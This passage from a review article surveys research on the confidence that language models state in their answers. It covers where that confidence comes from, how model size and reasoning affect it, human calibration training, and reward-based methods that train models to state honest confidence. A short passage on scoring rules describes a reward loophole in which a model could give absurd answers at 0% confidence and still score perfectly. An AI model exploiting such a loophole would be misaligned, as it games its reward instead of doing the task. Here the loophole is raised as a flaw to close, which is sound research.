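3. The method estimates how strongly each text influences the model's output.
4. It compares every content text with every confidence text, which makes 100 comparisons per question, and counts which has more influence.

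The third step uses gradients. A model's loss on a text is low when the model finds the text probable, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If two texts have similar gradients, a small training step on one also makes the other more probable. For a training text $d$ and a test sequence $z$, which contains the question, the answer, the confidence prompt and the stated number, the influence score is the cosine similarity

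$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d)\cdot\nabla \ell(z)}{\lVert\nabla \ell(d)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla \ell(z)\rVert}.$$

The final result, the content-over-confidence ratio, is the number of comparisons that content texts win divided by the number that confidence texts win. A ratio below 1 means texts resembling the request for confidence had more influence than texts about the subject. The table gives the ratios over five sets of questions.

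| Model | Pre-training texts | Post-training texts | Both | Both, with the stated number left out | Share of comparisons won by content texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate the language of confidence instead of basing its confidence on relevant facts. They also conclude that larger models are no better grounded in content than smaller ones, but they base this on only one 13-billion-parameter model and two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which is from an older generation.

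Xia and colleagues then applied the method to versions of four models saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR). The later stages raised the ratio in OLMo-7B and a Llama 3.1 8B model, but not in the two OLMo 2 models. These stages generally did not move a model's ratio from one side of 1 to the other, which the researchers take as a sign that pre-training matters more.

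The fifth column of the table is a problem for this interpretation. Xia and colleagues got almost the same ratios when they left the stated number out of the test sequence, which they count as evidence that the method is robust. But if the ratio hardly depends on the number, it probably reflects mostly the question, the answer and the prompt, and may explain little about why the model wrote 95% instead of 60%.

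The method also depends heavily on shared words. The search misses relevant texts with different wording and can return any text that contains "confidence". Xia and colleagues then take gradients only at the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. A text's gradient there is zero for every token it does not contain, so only tokens that appear in both texts add to the similarity. The later layers affect the size of the gradient, but shared words still influence both the search and the comparison.

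Different ways of summarizing the scores can give different results. In OLMo2-13B, the most influential text was usually a confidence text, but the content texts had higher scores on average. Influence scores also can't replace a retraining experiment, in which researchers remove texts from the training data and see whether the model's confidence changes. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such scores sometimes predict the results of retraining poorly.

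### What fine-tuning examples change

Some studies have changed the fine-tuning data directly, though they did not measure stated confidence. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained copies of LLaMA-7B on equal amounts of data from either Alpaca, which GPT-3 generated from 175 tasks written by people, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Alpaca harmed the calibration of token probabilities more, and the harm usually grew with longer training. The harm was smaller with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. RLHF after the Alpaca training caused no significant further harm.

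Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca does more damage because its examples are more alike. But the two datasets also differ in authorship, topics and style, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that SFT often changes token-based confidence when output quality has not changed. Both findings concern token probability, so they don't show that synthetic examples raise the confidence a model states.

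When Ulmer and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from each of four fine-tuning datasets, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it in Aya, OpenHermes and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every dataset except Aya, however, most of the phrases they found were neutral or ambiguous. Some fine-tuning data may therefore lean further toward certainty than Stack Exchange answers do.

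In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the fine-tuning examples contain facts the model does not know, as in Gao's argument. They asked the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

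The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where accuracy is a percentage, and $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned. The damage spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

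Fine-tuning labels can teach a model to respond differently when it doesn't know the answer, as Gekhman and colleagues showed. When half of the facts in the fine-tuning data were unknown to the model, it answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the best point in training. When the researchers replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%, while right answers fell only from 43.0% to 36.3%, so the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The researchers tested only one model and did not ask it for a confidence figure.

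*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If the same holds for confidence, a model whose unfamiliar examples all carry the same confidence, whether 95% or 30%, will write that number whenever a question is unfamiliar.

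### An experiment that would decide

The evidence that training data shape stated confidence is strongest for models' favourite numbers, which roughly follow their frequency in text, although tuning may affect which of them a model uses. The evidence is weaker for the high level of confidence. Answers on Stack Exchange contain more hedges than expressions of certainty, and base Llama 3.1 8B stated only about 50% confidence on average in Proskurina and colleagues' test, so if data raise the level, the fine-tuning examples are a likelier source than pre-training. No study has directly tested whether data explain why confidence varies so little between answers, though the proposed mechanism is convincing and the "I don't know" experiment is a close analogy. Stated confidence is easy to retrain, since Li and colleagues got good results with about 2,000 examples.

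A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same questions and answers, with no preference training, and change only the confidence statements:

- no statement of confidence
- "95%" after every answer
- a number equal to the base model's success rate on that question
- the same success rates, shuffled at random among the examples

If the copy trained without confidence statements still writes about 95% after every answer, the model doesn't need explicit examples of high confidence to do so. If that copy doesn't but the one trained on constant statements does, such examples are enough to cause it. The copy trained on shuffled numbers should learn to write many different numbers, but with an AUROC near 0.5, because the numbers in its examples were unrelated to the questions. If only the copy trained on matched numbers gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones,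 the model needs examples that tie the number to how likely its answer is to be right.

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) used the shuffled control to test a training method that leads reasoning models to write less as they reason. The method teaches them to state graded confidence partway through their work. Shuffling the confidence figures eliminated most of the reduction in length, and one of the two models wrote 4.0% more tokens than before.

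Success with matched numbers would not prove that a lack of them caused the ceiling in existing models. To test that, researchers would need to find the confidence statements in an open dataset such as Tülu 3 and retrain the same model with those statements removed or varied.

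## Whether larger and more capable models avoid the ceiling

Model size is the remaining possible explanation for the ceiling. Much of the clearest evidence of saturation comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger, so the ceiling could disappear as models grow.

Larger models might be better calibrated, or their stated confidence might vary more with whether the answer is right. These are separate claims, because even a model that always states 95% confidence becomes well calibrated once it gets 95% of its answers right.

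### Accuracy rising to meet a fixed number

Shen tested eleven small models from three families, with several sizes in each. Their median stated confidence was always 0.80 or higher. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises toward a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedge. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 models on the ARC science questions. Its fourth column adds ECE to accuracy, which gives an upper limit on each model's average stated confidence.

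| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Upper limit for mean stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 83.4% | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 97.9% | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 92.2% | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 94.1% | 0.655 |

From the smallest model to the largest, ECE fell by 47 points and accuracy rose by 58. The largest model also stated higher confidence on average than the smallest. Its average must have been at least 89.5% (its accuracy minus its ECE), while the smallest model's cannot have been above 83.4%. Lower stated confidence therefore contributed nothing to the fall in ECE.

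Discrimination improved much less. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for probes, a program that flags 20% of correct answers for checking would catch about 22% of the smallest model's errors and 39% of the largest model's.

The other families do not consistently show even this gain. From 1 to 8 billion parameters, the Llama models' accuracy on ARC rose from 26.4% to 75.8%, but their AUROC rose only from 0.531 to 0.538. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.509, slightly below the 1-billion-parameter version's 0.516. On TruthfulQA, however, the 12-billion-parameter model had the higher AUROC, 0.640 compared with 0.489.

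Some of these differences depend on the wording of the prompt. Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test on three models with a reworded request. With the original wording, AUROC was 0.489 for Gemma3-1B and 0.629 for Qwen2.5-14B. With the new wording, both were between 0.54 and 0.58, so the gap shrank from 0.14 to at most 0.04.

### A larger model below the ceiling

None of Shen's models has more than 14 billion parameters, so a change at larger sizes would not show up. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained all three from scratch on the same text, which makes this a cleaner test of size than most. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing.

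On the first task, stated confidence averaged 99.0% for the 7B model and 98.7% for the 13B model, and at least 99.6% of their answers had a stated confidence of 90% or more. The 70B model averaged 89.8%, and only 53% of its answers reached 90%. On the second task, the averages were 99.0% for the 7B model, 98.8% for the 13B and 93.8% for the 70B.

Overconfidence on the first task was 13.5 points for the 7B model and slightly below zero for the 70B model. Of that drop of about 15 points, 9 came from lower stated confidence and 6 from higher accuracy.

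This is the best evidence that model size affects the level of stated confidence. However, Rai and colleagues report no AUROC for stated confidence, so the study does not show whether the 70B model gave lower confidence to its wrong answers. Their ECE figures, and their conclusion that calibration has no consistent relation to size, concern token probability. They also fine-tuned each model on the task, apparently starting from the base version, so the result may not apply to instruction-tuned chat models.

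### Questions about images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with models that answer questions about medical images. It reports that scaling from 2 to 38 billion parameters does not resolve overconfidence. But its main comparison of model sizes measures confidence by agreement across 20 sampled answers. The results for stated confidence look somewhat better for the larger models.

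| Model | ECE, closed | AUROC, closed | ECE, open | AUROC, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.200 | 0.559 | 0.414 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.184 | 0.600 | 0.363 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.155 | 0.596 | 0.321 | 0.702 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.190 | 0.599 | 0.421 | 0.543 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.169 | 0.522 | 0.353 | 0.614 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.150 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.656 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.541 | 0.603 |
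| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.247 | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.613 |

ECE fell with model size on closed questions in every family. On open questions, changes in accuracy seem to explain most of the change in ECE. From the smallest Qwen3-VL model to the largest, accuracy rose by 11 points and ECE fell by 9. Between the 8B and 38B InternVL3 models, accuracy dropped by 10 points and ECE rose by 5. These accuracies come from the sampled answers, not the answers with a stated confidence, so the comparison with ECE is approximate. AUROC rose between the smallest and largest model of each family, but by as little as 0.01, and Qwen3-VL's did not improve beyond 8 billion parameters.

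*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in two sizes of Qwen2-VL, both quantized to 4 bits. The models identified dishes in 100 food photographs, shown clean and with blur, glare and other damage. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.61 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.69 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and that of token probability rose from 0.80 to 0.98. Ferdous concludes that the gap between the two signals widens with size.

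A third model in the same experiment, the 2B model without quantization, weakens that conclusion. Its AUROC was 0.95 for token probability and 0.56 for stated confidence, a wider gap than in the 7B model. Quantization had damaged the small model's token probabilities, so part of the apparent benefit of size may be that the larger model is less affected by quantization. The quantized 2B model also gave a usable confidence figure in only 64% of its replies. The 7B model always gave one, but in 8 of the 19 image conditions that figure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.60 or less.

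### Reasoning, effort and model generation

Many of the most capable models also write long reasoning before they answer, which could matter more than their size. In the life-expectancy test, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty far better than chat models did. But reasoning does not remove the ceiling by itself, since Qwen3-8B's confidence on mathematics problems still clustered near the top after long reasoning.

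Asking a model to reason before it answers changes the computation per answer but not the model's size or training. When Byun and colleagues had their eight models reason before giving an answer and a confidence figure, AUROC rose in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain, from 0.600 to 0.733 for Qwen3-VL-8B on closed questions, exceeds any gain from size in the table above. However, ECE got worse in 11 of the 16, so reasoning often improved the ranking of answers by confidence while moving the stated confidence further from the accuracy.

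*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen configurations of commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from famous books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The prompt defined a confidence of 25 as a random guess among the four options.

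They report Brier scores but no AUROC. The last column gives $a(1-a)$, the Brier score a model with accuracy $a$ would get by always stating $a$ as its confidence. Varying its confidence helped a model only if it scored lower than this.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
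| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

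Most of these models clearly beat the constant, which a saturated model cannot do. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that both size and reasoning effort improve calibration, because the larger model of each generation had the lower Brier score. In the GPT-5 family, though, the advantage of size disappears after adjusting for accuracy. GPT-5 Nano's score was 36% below its constant, and GPT-5's at standard effort was 35% below. The scoring slightly favors Nano, which gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions. The researchers counted each of those as a random guess at 25% confidence, which is well calibrated, although Nano did not report that confidence itself.

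The effort settings give the cleanest comparison because they all use the same model. Going from low to standard effort lowered the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, and high effort did not improve it further. Even the drop from low to standard effort is uncertain, because each setting had only three runs and the standard deviation at low effort was 0.016.

Model generation made at least as much difference as size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored better than Opus 4.1 and slightly better than Opus 4.5 (0.149), although Opus is the larger line. Developers change the training recipe, the data and often the size between generations, and they seldom publish the details, so outsiders can't tell which change helped. Newer models also didn't always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested, yet it scored far worse than it would have by giving every answer the same confidence,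 set near its accuracy.

The benchmark also makes good scores easier to get than everyday questions would. A quarter of its questions are plainly guesses. Suppose that a model with Opus 4.6's accuracy wrote 25% on those 50 questions and got a quarter of them right. If it then wrote 93% on everything else, matching its accuracy there, its Brier score would be about 0.096, better than Opus 4.6's, without separating right from wrong answers within either group. (The better models actually guessed right more often than that.)

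The order of models can change considerably with the task. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested each model on only 108 questions. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, 0.919, but the small, non-reasoning GPT-4.1 Nano came second with 0.873, ahead of GPT-4.1 Mini with 0.786 and GPT-5 Nano, a reasoning model, with 0.644.

### The newest models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, can still state nearly the same confidence on easy and hard tasks. In Sánchez's tests, it stated 97.9% confidence on average on a quiz about reading charts and got 97.1% right. On questions about a set of financial documents, with only the relevant documents supplied, it stated 98.5% confidence on average but got 82.9% right. It gave all 123 of its answers to the document questions a confidence of 90% or more. The model looked well calibrated on the quiz and about 16 points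 overconfident on the document questions.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better on the same document questions. It was right in 95% of the answers it rated 90 or above and 65% of those it rated from 80 to 89. If answers in the same confidence band count as ties, its AUROC is about 0.72, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is 0.5 because all its answers fall in one band. The test had only 41 different questions, each asked three times. The grader also sometimes rejected right answers for their format, so both models are probably less overconfident than measured.

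*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found quick improvement between model generations. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, and even the best of them gave right answers only 7.8 points more confidence than wrong ones. Among the leading models tested in July, that difference reached 12.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, though the same model was 16 points overconfident about financial documents.

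On tasks that are obviously very hard, new models state lower confidence, but it is still too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average forecast was 61.7%, and it settled about 10% of them. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure confidence in a finished answer, and choosing problems by forecast favours those where the model overestimates its chances. The forecasts did contain a little information, with a Brier score of 0.351, slightly better than the 0.357 that a constant forecast of 61.7% would have scored.

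Guessing who wrote a text is similarly hard. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but named the right person only 5% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 instead understated their confidence. They named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, compared with 3.1% and 3.3% for Carbon and Argon. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could judge an author's age. In five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

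These are narrow tasks, and for the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, there seems to be no published AUROC for stated confidence on ordinary questions. Calibration errors from hard exams are not a substitute. For its leaderboard on the 2,500 expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI calculates calibration error from the confidence each model states. When that confidence is nearly constant, the error shrinks as accuracy rises, even if the stated confidence stays the same.

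## Correcting overconfidence with feedback

Making a model larger or letting it reason longer does not reliably lead it to state lower confidence when it is wrong. Developers can train it to do this directly by comparing its stated confidence with whether its answer was right, then adjusting the model to close the gap. Psychologists tried a similar method on people decades earlier, with mixed results.

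### Training people

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people complete 11 training sessions, each with 200 probability judgments followed by detailed feedback. The participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

The speed of the improvement suggests that people learned a simple correction. Someone who finds that they are right 70% of the time when they say 90% can start saying 70% in those cases. They need only a summary of their past performance to do this, and they don't have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling a model's stated confidence makes much the same correction.

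The training carried over modestly to several related kinds of probability judgment and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before training, but that share is a rough estimate because the two experiments had only 24 trainees in total.

Results also depend on what the feedback contains. People given outcome feedback learn whether each answer was right, while people given calibration feedback learn how often they were right at each level of confidence. A single outcome reveals little about calibration, so people who learn only outcomes have to track their accuracy at each confidence level themselves.

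Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared outcome feedback with three kinds of feedback on performance. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved their calibration. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, measured calibration and discrimination separately and found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence.

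Feedback does not always work, however. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two much larger experiments, with 610 and 871 participants. They gave people feedback based on a scoring formula designed to be easy to understand, but calibration did not improve. They point out that the successful programmes usually involved intensive sessions with experienced instructors.

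Weather forecasters get a different kind of training, through daily practice. The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain to the public nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Forecasters soon find out whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, described experiments in four of the service's offices. In one, forecasters gave probability ranges for temperature. The well-calibrated forecasters in the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues typically had several years of experience with probabilities. But they also had good weather data, so feedback can't explain all of their calibration.

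Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that volunteers in a forecasting tournament predicted world events more accurately after a short course in probability, and that working in teams also helped. The tournament ranked the volunteers by Brier score, which developers have since adapted into a reward for training language models.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards candour

For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right and a stated confidence of $c$, the expected Brier loss has the same form as the score of a constant confidence:

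$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The expected loss is lowest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the true chance $p$ that the answer is correct. If the true chance is 60%, the expected loss is 0.3625 for stating 95% and 0.24 for stating 60%.

Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the distance between confidence and outcome, and the model is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.48 if it states 60% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%, so it lowers its penalty by exaggerating. One of Leng and colleagues' corrections to the reward had a similar flaw.

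The logarithmic rule is also proper. For a stated confidence $c$, its loss is $-\log c$ if the answer is right and $-\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong. With the same 60% chance of being right, the expected loss is 1.23 for stating 95% and 0.67 for stating 60%. The loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%, so this rule penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does.

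A reward for calibration alone leaves a loophole. With honest confidence, the expected Brier loss is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the answer is certainly right but also when it is certainly wrong. A model could give absurd answers with 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a point for being right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

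$$R = y - (c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is again the outcome (1 or 0). A right answer at 95% earns 0.9975, a wrong one at 95% earns −0.9025, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is again $c = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

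Damani and colleagues proved a similar result for other proper scoring rules whose penalties are bounded. The logarithmic rule is not bounded, and simply adding a point for being right does not close the loophole. With honest confidence, the expected reward would be

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong but −0.19 for one with an even chance. Whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would earn more by writing nonsense with 0% confidence.

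### Three ways to train the number

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR by training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained another copy with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The last three columns show averages over six other sets of questions, on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

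| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The copy in the middle row scored what a model would score if it always wrote 100%. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 63%, so a constant 100% would give an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are the measured values. The figures for the other questions also fit. This copy never stated its confidence during training, so the reward could not have favoured high numbers directly. Training for right answers seems to have pushed its confidence to the maximum as a side effect, though the base model's average confidence on HotpotQA may already have been as high as 93%.

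RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Its discrimination improved less. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62.1% confidence in every answer would have had a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

RLCR also has the model reason about its uncertainty before it states its confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards did this reasoning, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the reasoning, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09.

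*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule and avoids the loophole in another way. Training treats the model's answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence score that follows, so the model can't gain by answering badly. The method also caps the penalty by treating a confidence of 0 or 10 out of 10 as slightly less extreme.

Before training, the instruction-tuned model Llama 3 8B mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or above. After training on trivia questions, its scores covered much more of the scale. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for probes, a program that flags 20% of right answers would have caught about 30% of the errors before training and 75% after it.

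ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, does not need to sample a confidence figure at all. It reads the probability $q_i$ of every number from 0 to 100 and lowers the expected Brier loss over all of them,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

This loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. On HotpotQA, the method cut ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B, ECE fell only from 0.63 to 0.42.

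### Numbers the model never writes

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model writes, and a saturated model hardly ever writes a low confidence score. Wang and colleagues worked out how much this slows learning.

As before, $f_i$ is the score of the number $i$ and $q_i$ its probability. If writing it has an expected reward of $u_i$, the average reward is $J = \sum_j q_j u_j$. Raising one score makes its number more probable and all the others less so, and the effect on the average reward is

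$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial f_i} = q_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The factor $q_i$ is the problem. However good a number would be, training barely raises its score if the model hardly ever writes it.

Now suppose that the model writes one favourite number with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The average reward $J$ is then almost the same as the favourite's own reward. Squared errors lie between 0 and 1, so the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the gradient on the favourite's score is at most $\varepsilon$ as well. The other numbers have a total probability of only $\varepsilon$, so their gradients also add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Together,

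$$\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial f_i}\right| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

For a model that gives the same number 98% of the time, the total is at most 0.04.

If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, but states 95% confidence in 98 of 100 responses and 20% in the other two, the gradient that raises the score of "20" is 0.011. If it stated the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.141, about thirteen times as large. Wang and colleagues sampled eight responses per question, and all eight would state 95% about 85% of the time, so many training steps would also include no low number.

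ConfTuner's loss has the same weakness. It includes every number, which removes the randomness of sampling, but its gradient also contains the factor $q_i$, so training still shifts probability slowly away from a number that already has most of it. This may be one reason ConfTuner worked less well on Qwen.

Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem. If a training example contains the number 20, the gradient on that number's score is $1 - q_{20}$, or 0.98 in the example above. The gradient is largest when the model would never have written 20 on its own.

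When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the results partly matched the theory. The model kept using only a few confidence values, and its ECE fell during training while its AUROC did not rise. On their eight mathematics benchmarks, however, average AUROC rose from 0.719 before RLCR to 0.824 after it, so the concentration did not prevent all learning. The spread of scores after Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training also shows that reinforcement learning alone can move a model away from the values it uses most. The bound describes learning that starts slowly and speeds up as other values become more common and $\varepsilon$ grows, although Wang and colleagues saw little of this acceleration in their own training runs.

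### Teaching the low numbers first

Wang and colleagues' solution, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response then gets a target confidence that combines the share of right answers to that question, $s$, with whether this particular answer was right:

$$c^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}y.$$

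If the model gets a question right in 30 of 50 attempts, the right answers get a confidence target of 80% and the wrong ones get 30%. The average target is still 60%, the model's success rate on that question.

The model answered many questions correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew the same number of examples for every target value. They trained the model on the confidence figure in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer was correct, so that it would not learn to repeat its mistakes.

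The table shows averages over eight familiar benchmarks, all in mathematics like the training data, and eight unfamiliar ones, mostly about facts and reading. ECE is in percentage points.

| Training | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 0.719 | 46.9 | 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 31.5 | 0.732 | 51.5 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 14.2 | 0.799 | 25.5 | 0.612 |
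| RLCR only | 14.5 | 0.824 | 31.2 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6 | 0.863 | 18.2 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone lowered confidence as much as RLCR did on familiar tasks and more on unfamiliar ones, but it made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar tasks. RLCR improved this ability on both kinds of task, and combining the two methods worked best. Adding CalibSFT to four other reinforcement-learning methods, including Rewarding Doubt, also lowered ECE and raised AUROC, with slightly higher accuracy on average.

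On unfamiliar tasks, adding CalibSFT to RLCR lowered the Brier score from 0.311 to 0.232, mostly by correcting the overall level of stated confidence. A model with the same accuracy that stated 45.7% for every answer would have scored 0.248, so RLCR alone did worse than that constant and the combination did only slightly better. On the mathematics benchmarks, the combination scored 0.128, compared with 0.220 for a constant.

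CalibSFT's target mixes the difficulty of the question with the quality of one answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a reasoning model should state the two separately. Their model gives one confidence figure before it reasons and another after it answers. Training compares the first with the model's success rate on the question and the second with whether that answer was right. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best single-figure method. A 30-billion-parameter model also had the lowest ECE, but not the best AUROC or Brier score.

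### What a model learns about its own accuracy

Training that improves the scores may teach a model something narrower than knowing when it is right. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics for training and testing.

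Before training, the confidence a model stated had an average correlation of only 0.04 with its accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure comes from a probe that Yax and colleagues trained together with the model, not from confidence the model stated. The increase therefore combines the effect of feedback with a change in how the researchers measured confidence, and it doesn't show that stated confidence would improve as much. The training also left the adapted copies of the model unable to answer questions.

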